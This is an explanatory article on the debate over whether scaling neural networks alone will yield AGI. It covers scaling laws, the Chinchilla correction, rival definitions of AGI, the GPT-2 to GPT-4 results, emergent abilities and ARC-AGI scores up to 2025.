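# Will Scaling Alone Produce Artificial General Intelligence? The Expert Disagreement and Its Test Cases

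## The question and the terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Some AI researchers expect it to come from the kind of neural network that companies already train, given more computing power, more data and more practice at solving problems. Others think it needs a different architecture, or a way of learning that nobody has yet built into a leading system. Which side is right affects how soon AGI might arrive and what kind of system safety researchers should prepare for.

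"Scaling" means increasing computing power, data or model size while keeping the method largely the same. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that scaling has improved AI systems, but they disagree about whether it is enough on its own to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), splits the dispute into two questions: whether the gains will continue as developers spend more on computing, and whether the resulting abilities will ever amount to general intelligence. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the researchers checked it.) Many critics of scaling answer yes to the first question and no to the second, because they expect test scores to keep rising but don't think this will lead to AGI.

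### What "alone" leaves out

The narrow reading of "scaling alone" is that pretraining larger language models on more text is enough to produce artificial general intelligence. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training.

On the broad reading, developers scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute while making gradual refinements. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward instead of by imitating text. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on an answer.

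The new-ideas view rejects both readings. It holds that AGI needs an architecture or learning method that today's leading systems lack.

Suppose a company pretrains a language model, and the model fails a set of hard mathematics problems. The company then has the model attempt many thousands of practice problems with checkable answers, rewards the correct attempts, and connects the model to a tool that runs Python code. The model then writes short programs, reads the results, and solves most of the original set. Did scaling cause the improvement?

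On the narrow reading, this result does not count as a success for scaling alone, because the text-trained model failed until it was given another kind of training and a piece of ordinary software. The broad reading does count it, since reinforcement learning and inference compute are among the things being scaled and a code tool is a modest refinement. Sarma and colleagues describe the pro-scaling position this way, and they include tool use and document retrieval in it.

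The new-ideas view is harder to score, but the success counts against it, because the view concerns what today's leading systems lack, and by 2026 they have code tools. A critic can point out that a Python interpreter follows explicit rules, so combining one with a neural network makes a neurosymbolic system (a neural network joined to rules, code or logic), which critics were asking for all along. That may be fair as history, but a critic who wants to keep the view has to name something else that is missing, ideally before the next result comes in.

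No sharp line separates a gradual refinement from a new idea, and a proposal by the computer scientist Edward Chang is a good test of where to draw it. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) agrees that language models are insufficient for AGI but considers them a necessary foundation. He wants to add a layer that checks answers against reasoning, keeps a record of commitments and decides when to stop. Chang presents this layer as the missing component, but a supporter of scaling could call it a better harness, meaning the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and lets it use tools. A reasonable rule is to ask whether the addition changes the network or how it learns. If the same kind of model succeeds with better software around it, the broad reading still holds.

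Measurement raises the same difficulty. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness. A tool can also replace the ability that a test was meant to measure. With internet access, for example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. In the mathematics example, the company could learn a good deal by running the trained model on the problems again with the code tool switched off.

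### Pretraining, loss and architecture

Pretraining starts with a very large body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program measures how far off the model was from the actual next token, then slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody gives the model lessons in grammar or arithmetic at this stage. It learns whatever it does of either because doing so improves its predictions.

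Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 100 percent gives a loss of 0, 50 percent gives 0.69, and 14 percent gives just under 2. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, usually from text the model wasn't trained on.

A network's architecture specifies which operations it performs, in what order, and which parts feed into which. Training changes the network's parameters but not its architecture. Practically all large language models use the Transformer, a 2017 architecture in which the network's processing of each token can draw directly on the tokens before it. Its inventors designed it for machine translation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes its spread to computers' ability to train it on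 many pieces of text in parallel and to the supply of text on the internet. Adding layers to a Transformer counts as scaling because the architecture stays the same, whereas a network that predicted abstract states of a scene instead of tokens would have a different architecture.

Kearns gives the usual argument for why learning to predict text should lead towards intelligence. Internet text records the results of human thinking, such as political arguments, mathematical reasoning and recalled facts, so a model that predicts the text better also models those results better. But Kearns distinguishes accuracy on unseen text, which scaling laws describe, from intelligent behaviour, which the founders of AI set out to produce.

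### Sutton's argument from history

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods which use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a wide margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, researchers gain by building their own knowledge of a subject into a program. Over a longer period, he argues, that approach levels off and even hinders progress, while simpler methods improve with each new generation of machines.

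The essay's main cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

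In the essay, Sutton does not mention language models, claim that any existing architecture is sufficient, or say how much computing would be. His cases are mixed evidence for scaling alone. Chess comes closest to supporting it, since deep search was an old method and the winners ran it on special hardware. In Go, speech and vision, the winners had a new method as well as more computation. So the essay supports a preference for methods that keep improving as computing grows. People who believe new ideas are needed can accept that and look for the next such method. Sutton also wants "agents that can discover like we can" and warns against building in what people have already discovered. It is fair to ask the scaling camp whether a network trained on humanity's writings discovers things or mostly contains what others discovered.

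### Two scaling laws

Ten months after Sutton's essay, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which measured the effect of scale on language models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute (the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations). The researchers trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves. When they allocated compute optimally, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05.

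Ten times the compute therefore multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent improvement. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2 to the power 20). The trends were strikingly regular, and some held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. That finding encouraged people to build bigger networks instead of adjusting their design, but the comparison covered only Transformers and leaves open what a different architecture might do. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curves, but noted that the curves would eventually have to flatten before loss reached zero.

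Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by the same factor, a little over three. Part of the difference arose because the earlier team used a single learning-rate schedule for all runs, which understated how well short runs could perform.

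The DeepMind team tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but did better on a wide range of tests. On the broad reading, the new recipe is a typical gradual refinement.

Their formula is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

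L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for the best possible predictor, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Only these two terms can shrink, so together they make up the reducible loss.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. If both the model and the data are ten times larger, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, to 0.038. The data penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.91, to 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving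 the reducible part of the loss in this way takes about a hundred times as much compute.

The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted those points badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it had averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding in the printed exponents added to the error. The corrected fit agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter and still supports the advice to grow model and data together.

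| | Original constants (2022) | Corrected constants (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible part at that size | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Loss with ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Reducible part with ten times both | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Share of the reducible part remaining | 50% | 44% |

The correction changed the estimated minimum loss by about as much as the original formula predicted loss would fall with a hundredfold increase in compute. This matters for anyone using these formulas to estimate how close a model is to perfect prediction.

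A larger limitation is that the formula predicts only loss. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, as a geometric average, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16 percent. Researchers cannot calculate from those two figures whether the better model can prove a theorem or run a small business, so they have to find that out separately.

Chinchilla's results suggest that prediction and ability improve together, but only loosely. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large mixed collection, and its average on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, was 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher than Gopher's. Yet it scored 32 percent on the college mathematics questions, where Gopher had scored 37, and did slightly worse in formal logic. Those tests are short, so the gaps may be due to chance. Still,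 nobody could have derived the results for each subject from the loss.

The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning, inference compute or tools. Taken by itself, it is evidence about the narrow reading only.

### What counts as general intelligence

People can agree about every experiment and still disagree about AGI because they define it differently. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, most people accepted what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who has compared the coding ability of its model Claude with that of the company's best engineers and suggested that a kind of AGI may already exist.

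OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It does not specify which work qualifies or how much of it counts as "most".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological definition, under which an AI counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include both the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the deep-learning critic Gary Marcus. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retaining new information.

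Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but would report a separate result for each, with no total. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence.

The choice among these definitions can settle the argument before any evidence comes in. Suppose scaling produces a system that does most paid work better than people do but forgets each job once it is done. The system is arguably AGI under the charter's definition, which would make the scaling camp right. But it cannot score above 90 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because the other 10 percent is for lasting learning from experience, one of the things that supporters of new ideas most often call for.

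A system that writes notes to a file and reads them back the next day might meet Burnell and colleagues' standard for memory, because they judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the system has the underlying ability, and are wary of tests it can pass by compensating for a lack of that ability.

Wording matters a great deal in this dispute but does not account for all of it. In one survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of the goal produced median predicted dates 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

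### Where seven researchers stand

Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper and chief executive of Anthropic, is close to the broad reading. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, through a loop in which AI that is good at coding and research helps build the next generation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, leans towards new ideas, and said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is somewhere between the camps, and has said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go but will probably also need one or two further breakthroughs.

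Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that models which generate text token by token cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack sensory grounding, the ability to plan, and a world model (an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts how much deep learning of any kind can achieve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises an argument by François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it general reasoning. Sutton, whose essay supporters of scaling often quote, sides with the critics of language models. He argued in another 2025 interview with Patel that such models have no real goals and do not learn from their own experience.

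## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: the first tests of the scaling hypothesis

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the text of web pages. It wrote fluent paragraphs and could be used for tasks it hadn't been trained for, though it mostly did them badly. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it got 4 percent right. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in several sizes, and the larger versions predicted text better and scored higher. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), that trend led the company to train a much larger model.

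### The GPT-3 experiment

Brown, Mann and colleagues reported the result in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020). They kept GPT-2's architecture, except for a change to how some layers attend to earlier text, and trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Since the method hardly changed, this was a fairly clean test of the narrow reading of "scaling alone".

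At the time, people usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a large enough model could do such tasks without fine-tuning. They wrote a prompt with some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and had the model continue the text. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn from the examples only while reading them. They called this in-context learning.

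Loss stayed very close to Kaplan and colleagues' power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 29.9 percent on Natural Questions, while a fine-tuned model got 36.6 percent. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it got 71.2 percent and beat a fine-tuned system that could look up documents.

Arithmetic changed far more abruptly. These are the shares of two-digit additions that each model got right:

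| Parameters | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 0.7% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 0.7% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5% | 19.6% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

GPT-3 also got 80 percent of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17 of them. Many of its mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall.

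Performance on some tasks hardly improved with model size. None of the eight models could spell a reversed word forwards. Their input is split into tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, rather than into letters. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance.

### What each side expected

A few months before GPT-3 appeared, Gary Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposed an alternative research programme to build neurosymbolic systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. Marcus described the knowledge that networks such as GPT-2 gather from text as "spotty and pointillistic" and never reliable.

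That April, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made a forecast that was easier to test. They noted that doubling the size of the best model had gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". The forecast failed on this benchmark within weeks, when GPT-3 raised the record from 68 percent to 76 with no examples, and to 86 with examples showing that the answer should be a single word. Brown and colleagues found part of LAMBADA in their training data, but their analysis suggested that the overlap barely affected the score.

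The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave the fullest statement of the opposite view in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern argued that simple networks develop intelligence when they train on varied enough data at a large enough scale. More sophisticated behaviour should emerge because, past a certain point, it is the easiest remaining way for the networks to improve their predictions.

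According to this argument, a model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words occur together. Each step greatly reduces its average error. The remaining skills are harder to learn and reduce the error less. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" makes mistakes that any reader would notice, yet by Gwern's estimate, learning to get the pronouns right would reduce its average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Learning to keep track of who is alive in a story would reduce it even less. So the last small reductions in error should require the most understanding, and a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to reason roughly as well as they do.

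Gwern also wrote that this might fail in practice because the necessary text might not exist, the required models might be impossibly large, or the architecture might stop improving before it learned anything abstract. GPT-3 did not rule out these problems, but it showed that the curve continued well past the point where Gwern had expected it to bend. He therefore predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be feasible and useful, and that they would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns, by about ten trillion parameters.

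He miscalculated how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73 and concluded that it had halved, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since a modest fall in loss accompanied a large change in what the model could do. He then extended the curve to a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's compute and got a loss of 1.24. He wrote that he didn't know what such a model would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

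Many readers were unimpressed by GPT-3. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), recalled that the consensus at first was that the paper was a disappointment. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis went further. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published six prompts that GPT-3 had continued absurdly:

- After someone drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead."
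- To get a table through a doorway, it cut the door in half with a table saw.
- A lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit.
- Asked where clothes were that someone had left at the dry cleaner's, it replied "I have a lot of clothes."
- A character offered to buy a present just after hearing that the recipient already had one.
- A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended with the founding of a cremation association.

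Their explanation was that GPT-3 learns how words go together and nothing about the world the words describe. More data would make it more fluent, they wrote, but "it does not make for trustworthy intelligence". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, similarly described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of that paper concerns other problems with large models, such as energy use and biased training text, and it doesn't list tasks that a larger model would fail. A sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, came closer to a testable prediction. Its writer expected larger models to be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.

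### The critics' examples on later models

The six examples show that GPT-3 could fail badly, but not how often it did. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to the model, so a colleague ran a small number of prompts for them, and they published a selection. They found that GPT-3 answered the juice question correctly when they rewrote it as a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures. A supporter of scaling would say that GPT-3 had the knowledge but the first prompt failed to elicit it. Marcus and Davis replied that a user cannot know beforehand which wording will work.

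GPT-2 had already failed the dry-cleaner question, so a hundredfold increase in size did not fix the problem. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's published prompts on a more recent version of GPT-3 and found that many of the failures had gone. Published prompts make a poor retest, though, because developers can read them too. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), describes a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier invented explanations about corn, krill and North Korean phones, but now it gave the same sensible reply every time, that there was no known reason. The model might have improved in general, or OpenAI might have corrected it on that question.

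Larger tests of the same kinds of reasoning are more informative. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GPT-3 scored 79 percent, and people score about 96. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 95. On WinoGrande, GPT-3 scored 78 percent and GPT-4 scored 87.5. GPT-4 made ordinary mistakes about objects and situations much less often than GPT-3.

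OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 states that the model still makes up facts and reasoning errors, although it scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the company's internal tests of factual accuracy. Marcus and Davis were wrong if they meant that size could not fix examples like theirs. But their main complaint was that the models could not be trusted, and GPT-4, though considerably better, still could not be relied on without checking.

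### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Other abilities showed the same kind of jump as two-digit addition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored at or near chance and models above some size scored well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and pointed out that extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted such an ability.

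GPT-3's developers suggested that the model might have failed on Word in Context because its architecture reads text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model that reads both ways. Google's PaLM also reads in one direction. It was still close to chance at 62 billion parameters but clearly above chance at 540 billion, so more scale was enough to beat chance without a different design.

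There is a simpler explanation for some of the jumps. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5:

| Chance of each digit being right | Average digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |
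| 0.99 | 4.95 | 95% |

As p, the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9, the number of correct digits rises by half, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 8 percent to 59 percent. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will therefore make steady progress look sudden. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the effect looks stronger when there are few models to plot, as with GPT-3, which had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

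Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way a test is scored can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit or none on multiple-choice questions. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it would take to correct each answer, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They could also make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They allowed that some genuine jumps might exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

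This appears to explain only part of the two-digit addition result. If every answer had three digits, the fifty-example scores would imply that the chance of getting each digit right rose from about 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.49 at 6.7 billion parameters and 0.82 at 13 billion. That rise is much smoother than the one in the raw scores, but a large part of it still occurs in a single doubling of size. The calculation is rough, since some answers have two digits and errors in neighbouring digits are not independent.

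Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models even while accuracy stayed flat. But they also noted that several of the jumps in accuracy occur on tasks where the model only picks from a few options, so the lack of partial credit for long answers cannot fully explain the jumps.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on multiple-choice exams. Although this probability can change smoothly, it stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to climb. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add, identical except for their random starting values. Their results fell into two separate clusters, even on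 a continuous score. If the same holds for very large models, the result of a training run depends partly on luck, and fitting a curve to average results would not remove that uncertainty.

It is therefore reasonable to think that scoring rules produced many of the reported jumps and that some were real. The difference may not matter much to someone using a model. An accountant has no use for sums with four correct digits out of five, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and for planning purposes the ability does arrive suddenly. In the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, Gwern suggests that the loss curve may be the average of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, each abrupt but too small to see in the average, which would explain how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly.

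Emergent abilities are also weaker evidence for scaling alone than the term suggests. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice its size, did not. Better training text and differences in design may explain this. Google researchers first found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only once the model had around 68 billion parameters, but others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale is only one way to obtain an ability, and that some abilities may never emerge from it.

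### Predicting GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. To do this, its engineers trained small models by the same method, none using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve had the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the floor, like E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

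The engineers then tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability using HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. A solution counts only if it passes the tests supplied with the problem. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the pass rate itself. The worked example shows why that helps. The logarithm of p^5 is five times the logarithm of p, so taking logarithms turns a sharply rising score into one that changes at the same pace as p. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

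This is good evidence that developers can forecast some abilities once smaller models have begun to show them. It doesn't show that they can forecast abilities that smaller models lack entirely, and the engineers had left out the problems that came closest to testing this. Trends can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which models judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

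OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, training data or compute, so outsiders could not check how much of the improvement came from scale. But it compared the model before and after the final stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning on people's judgements of its answers. The model averaged 73.7 percent across a range of exams before this stage and 74.0 percent after it, so nearly all of that ability came from pretraining, which is consistent with the narrow reading. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, pretraining alone brought little improvement over the previous model, and most of the gain came from the final stage.

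By 2023, supporters of scaling had been right that loss would keep falling along a predictable curve and that performance would improve across a wide range of tasks. But neither side could predict which abilities would appear at what model size. Researchers learned only by training the models that two-digit addition became dependable somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and that comparing the meanings of a word took 540 billion.

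## The ARC-AGI puzzles, 2019 to 2026

GPT-4 did well on examinations and language tests that resembled much of its training text. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had argued in 2019 that such scores are weak evidence of intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

A developer can raise a chess program's rating by writing in more chess knowledge or having it play another million games, but neither helps it learn a new card game. By Chollet's definition, if two programs play equally well but one needed a hundred games of practice and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent. Since developers can increase skill with training data, a fair test has to use unfamiliar tasks and account for the knowledge each system started with.

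Chollet's argument directly challenged the narrow reading of "scaling alone". If he was right, a larger model trained on more text would handle more of the tasks people write about but still fail at simple ones nobody had written about.

### What a puzzle looks like

Chollet published the paper with his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. The rules draw only on "core knowledge", meaning ideas people pick up early in life without schooling, such as that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

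Models receive the grids as digits, one for each colour. Here is an invented puzzle in the same format:

```
Example 1
4 0 0 0 0        4 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0   ->   0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0        0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

Example 2
2 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        2 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3   ->   0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
0 3 0 3 0 3 0 0        0 3 2 3 0 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3        0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3

Test
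7 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 3   ->   ?
0 3 0 0 0 3 0 0 3
0 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 3
```

The simplest rule that fits both examples is to use the corner colour to fill any space that the 3s completely enclose. In the first example, the corner colour reappears in the middle of the shape, which would also fit a rule that puts that colour at the centre of every shape. But in the second example, the shape on the right has a gap in its side and stays empty. In the test grid, therefore, the shape on the left stays empty, and the two enclosed cells on the right become 7s.

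People take about 30 seconds over an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-1, from GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 scored 0 percent on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Over roughly the same period, language models almost caught up with people on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense. The winner of a 2020 contest got about 20 percent of the puzzles right with a much cruder method, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations.

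In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly contests and maintains the tests. The best entry in its first contest scored 53.5 percent. It relied on test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters using a new puzzle's examples before answering.

That December, OpenAI's o3 passed it. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 75.7 percent on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps from the public, within the foundation's compute limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 percent, roughly halving its share of wrong answers. Chollet said that o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

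OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This was within the rules, since ARC Prize offered them for training and the hidden puzzles were different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the 100 hidden puzzles as a check for overfitting, which is when a model fits its training material so closely that it does poorly on anything else. Still, people can solve the puzzles without practice, and some of the jump from GPT-4o may reflect o3's familiarity with the format.

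The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the jump to reasoning at the time of answering. According to the paper, a model with pretraining alone can recall and blend patterns from its training data but cannot work out a rule it hasn't met. As of March 2026, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning, which is some of the clearest evidence so far against the narrow reading.

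### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of practice

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence, and people need about five minutes for each. Reasoning models scored below 10 percent at first. The best team in that year's contest reached 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 percent by the end of the year.

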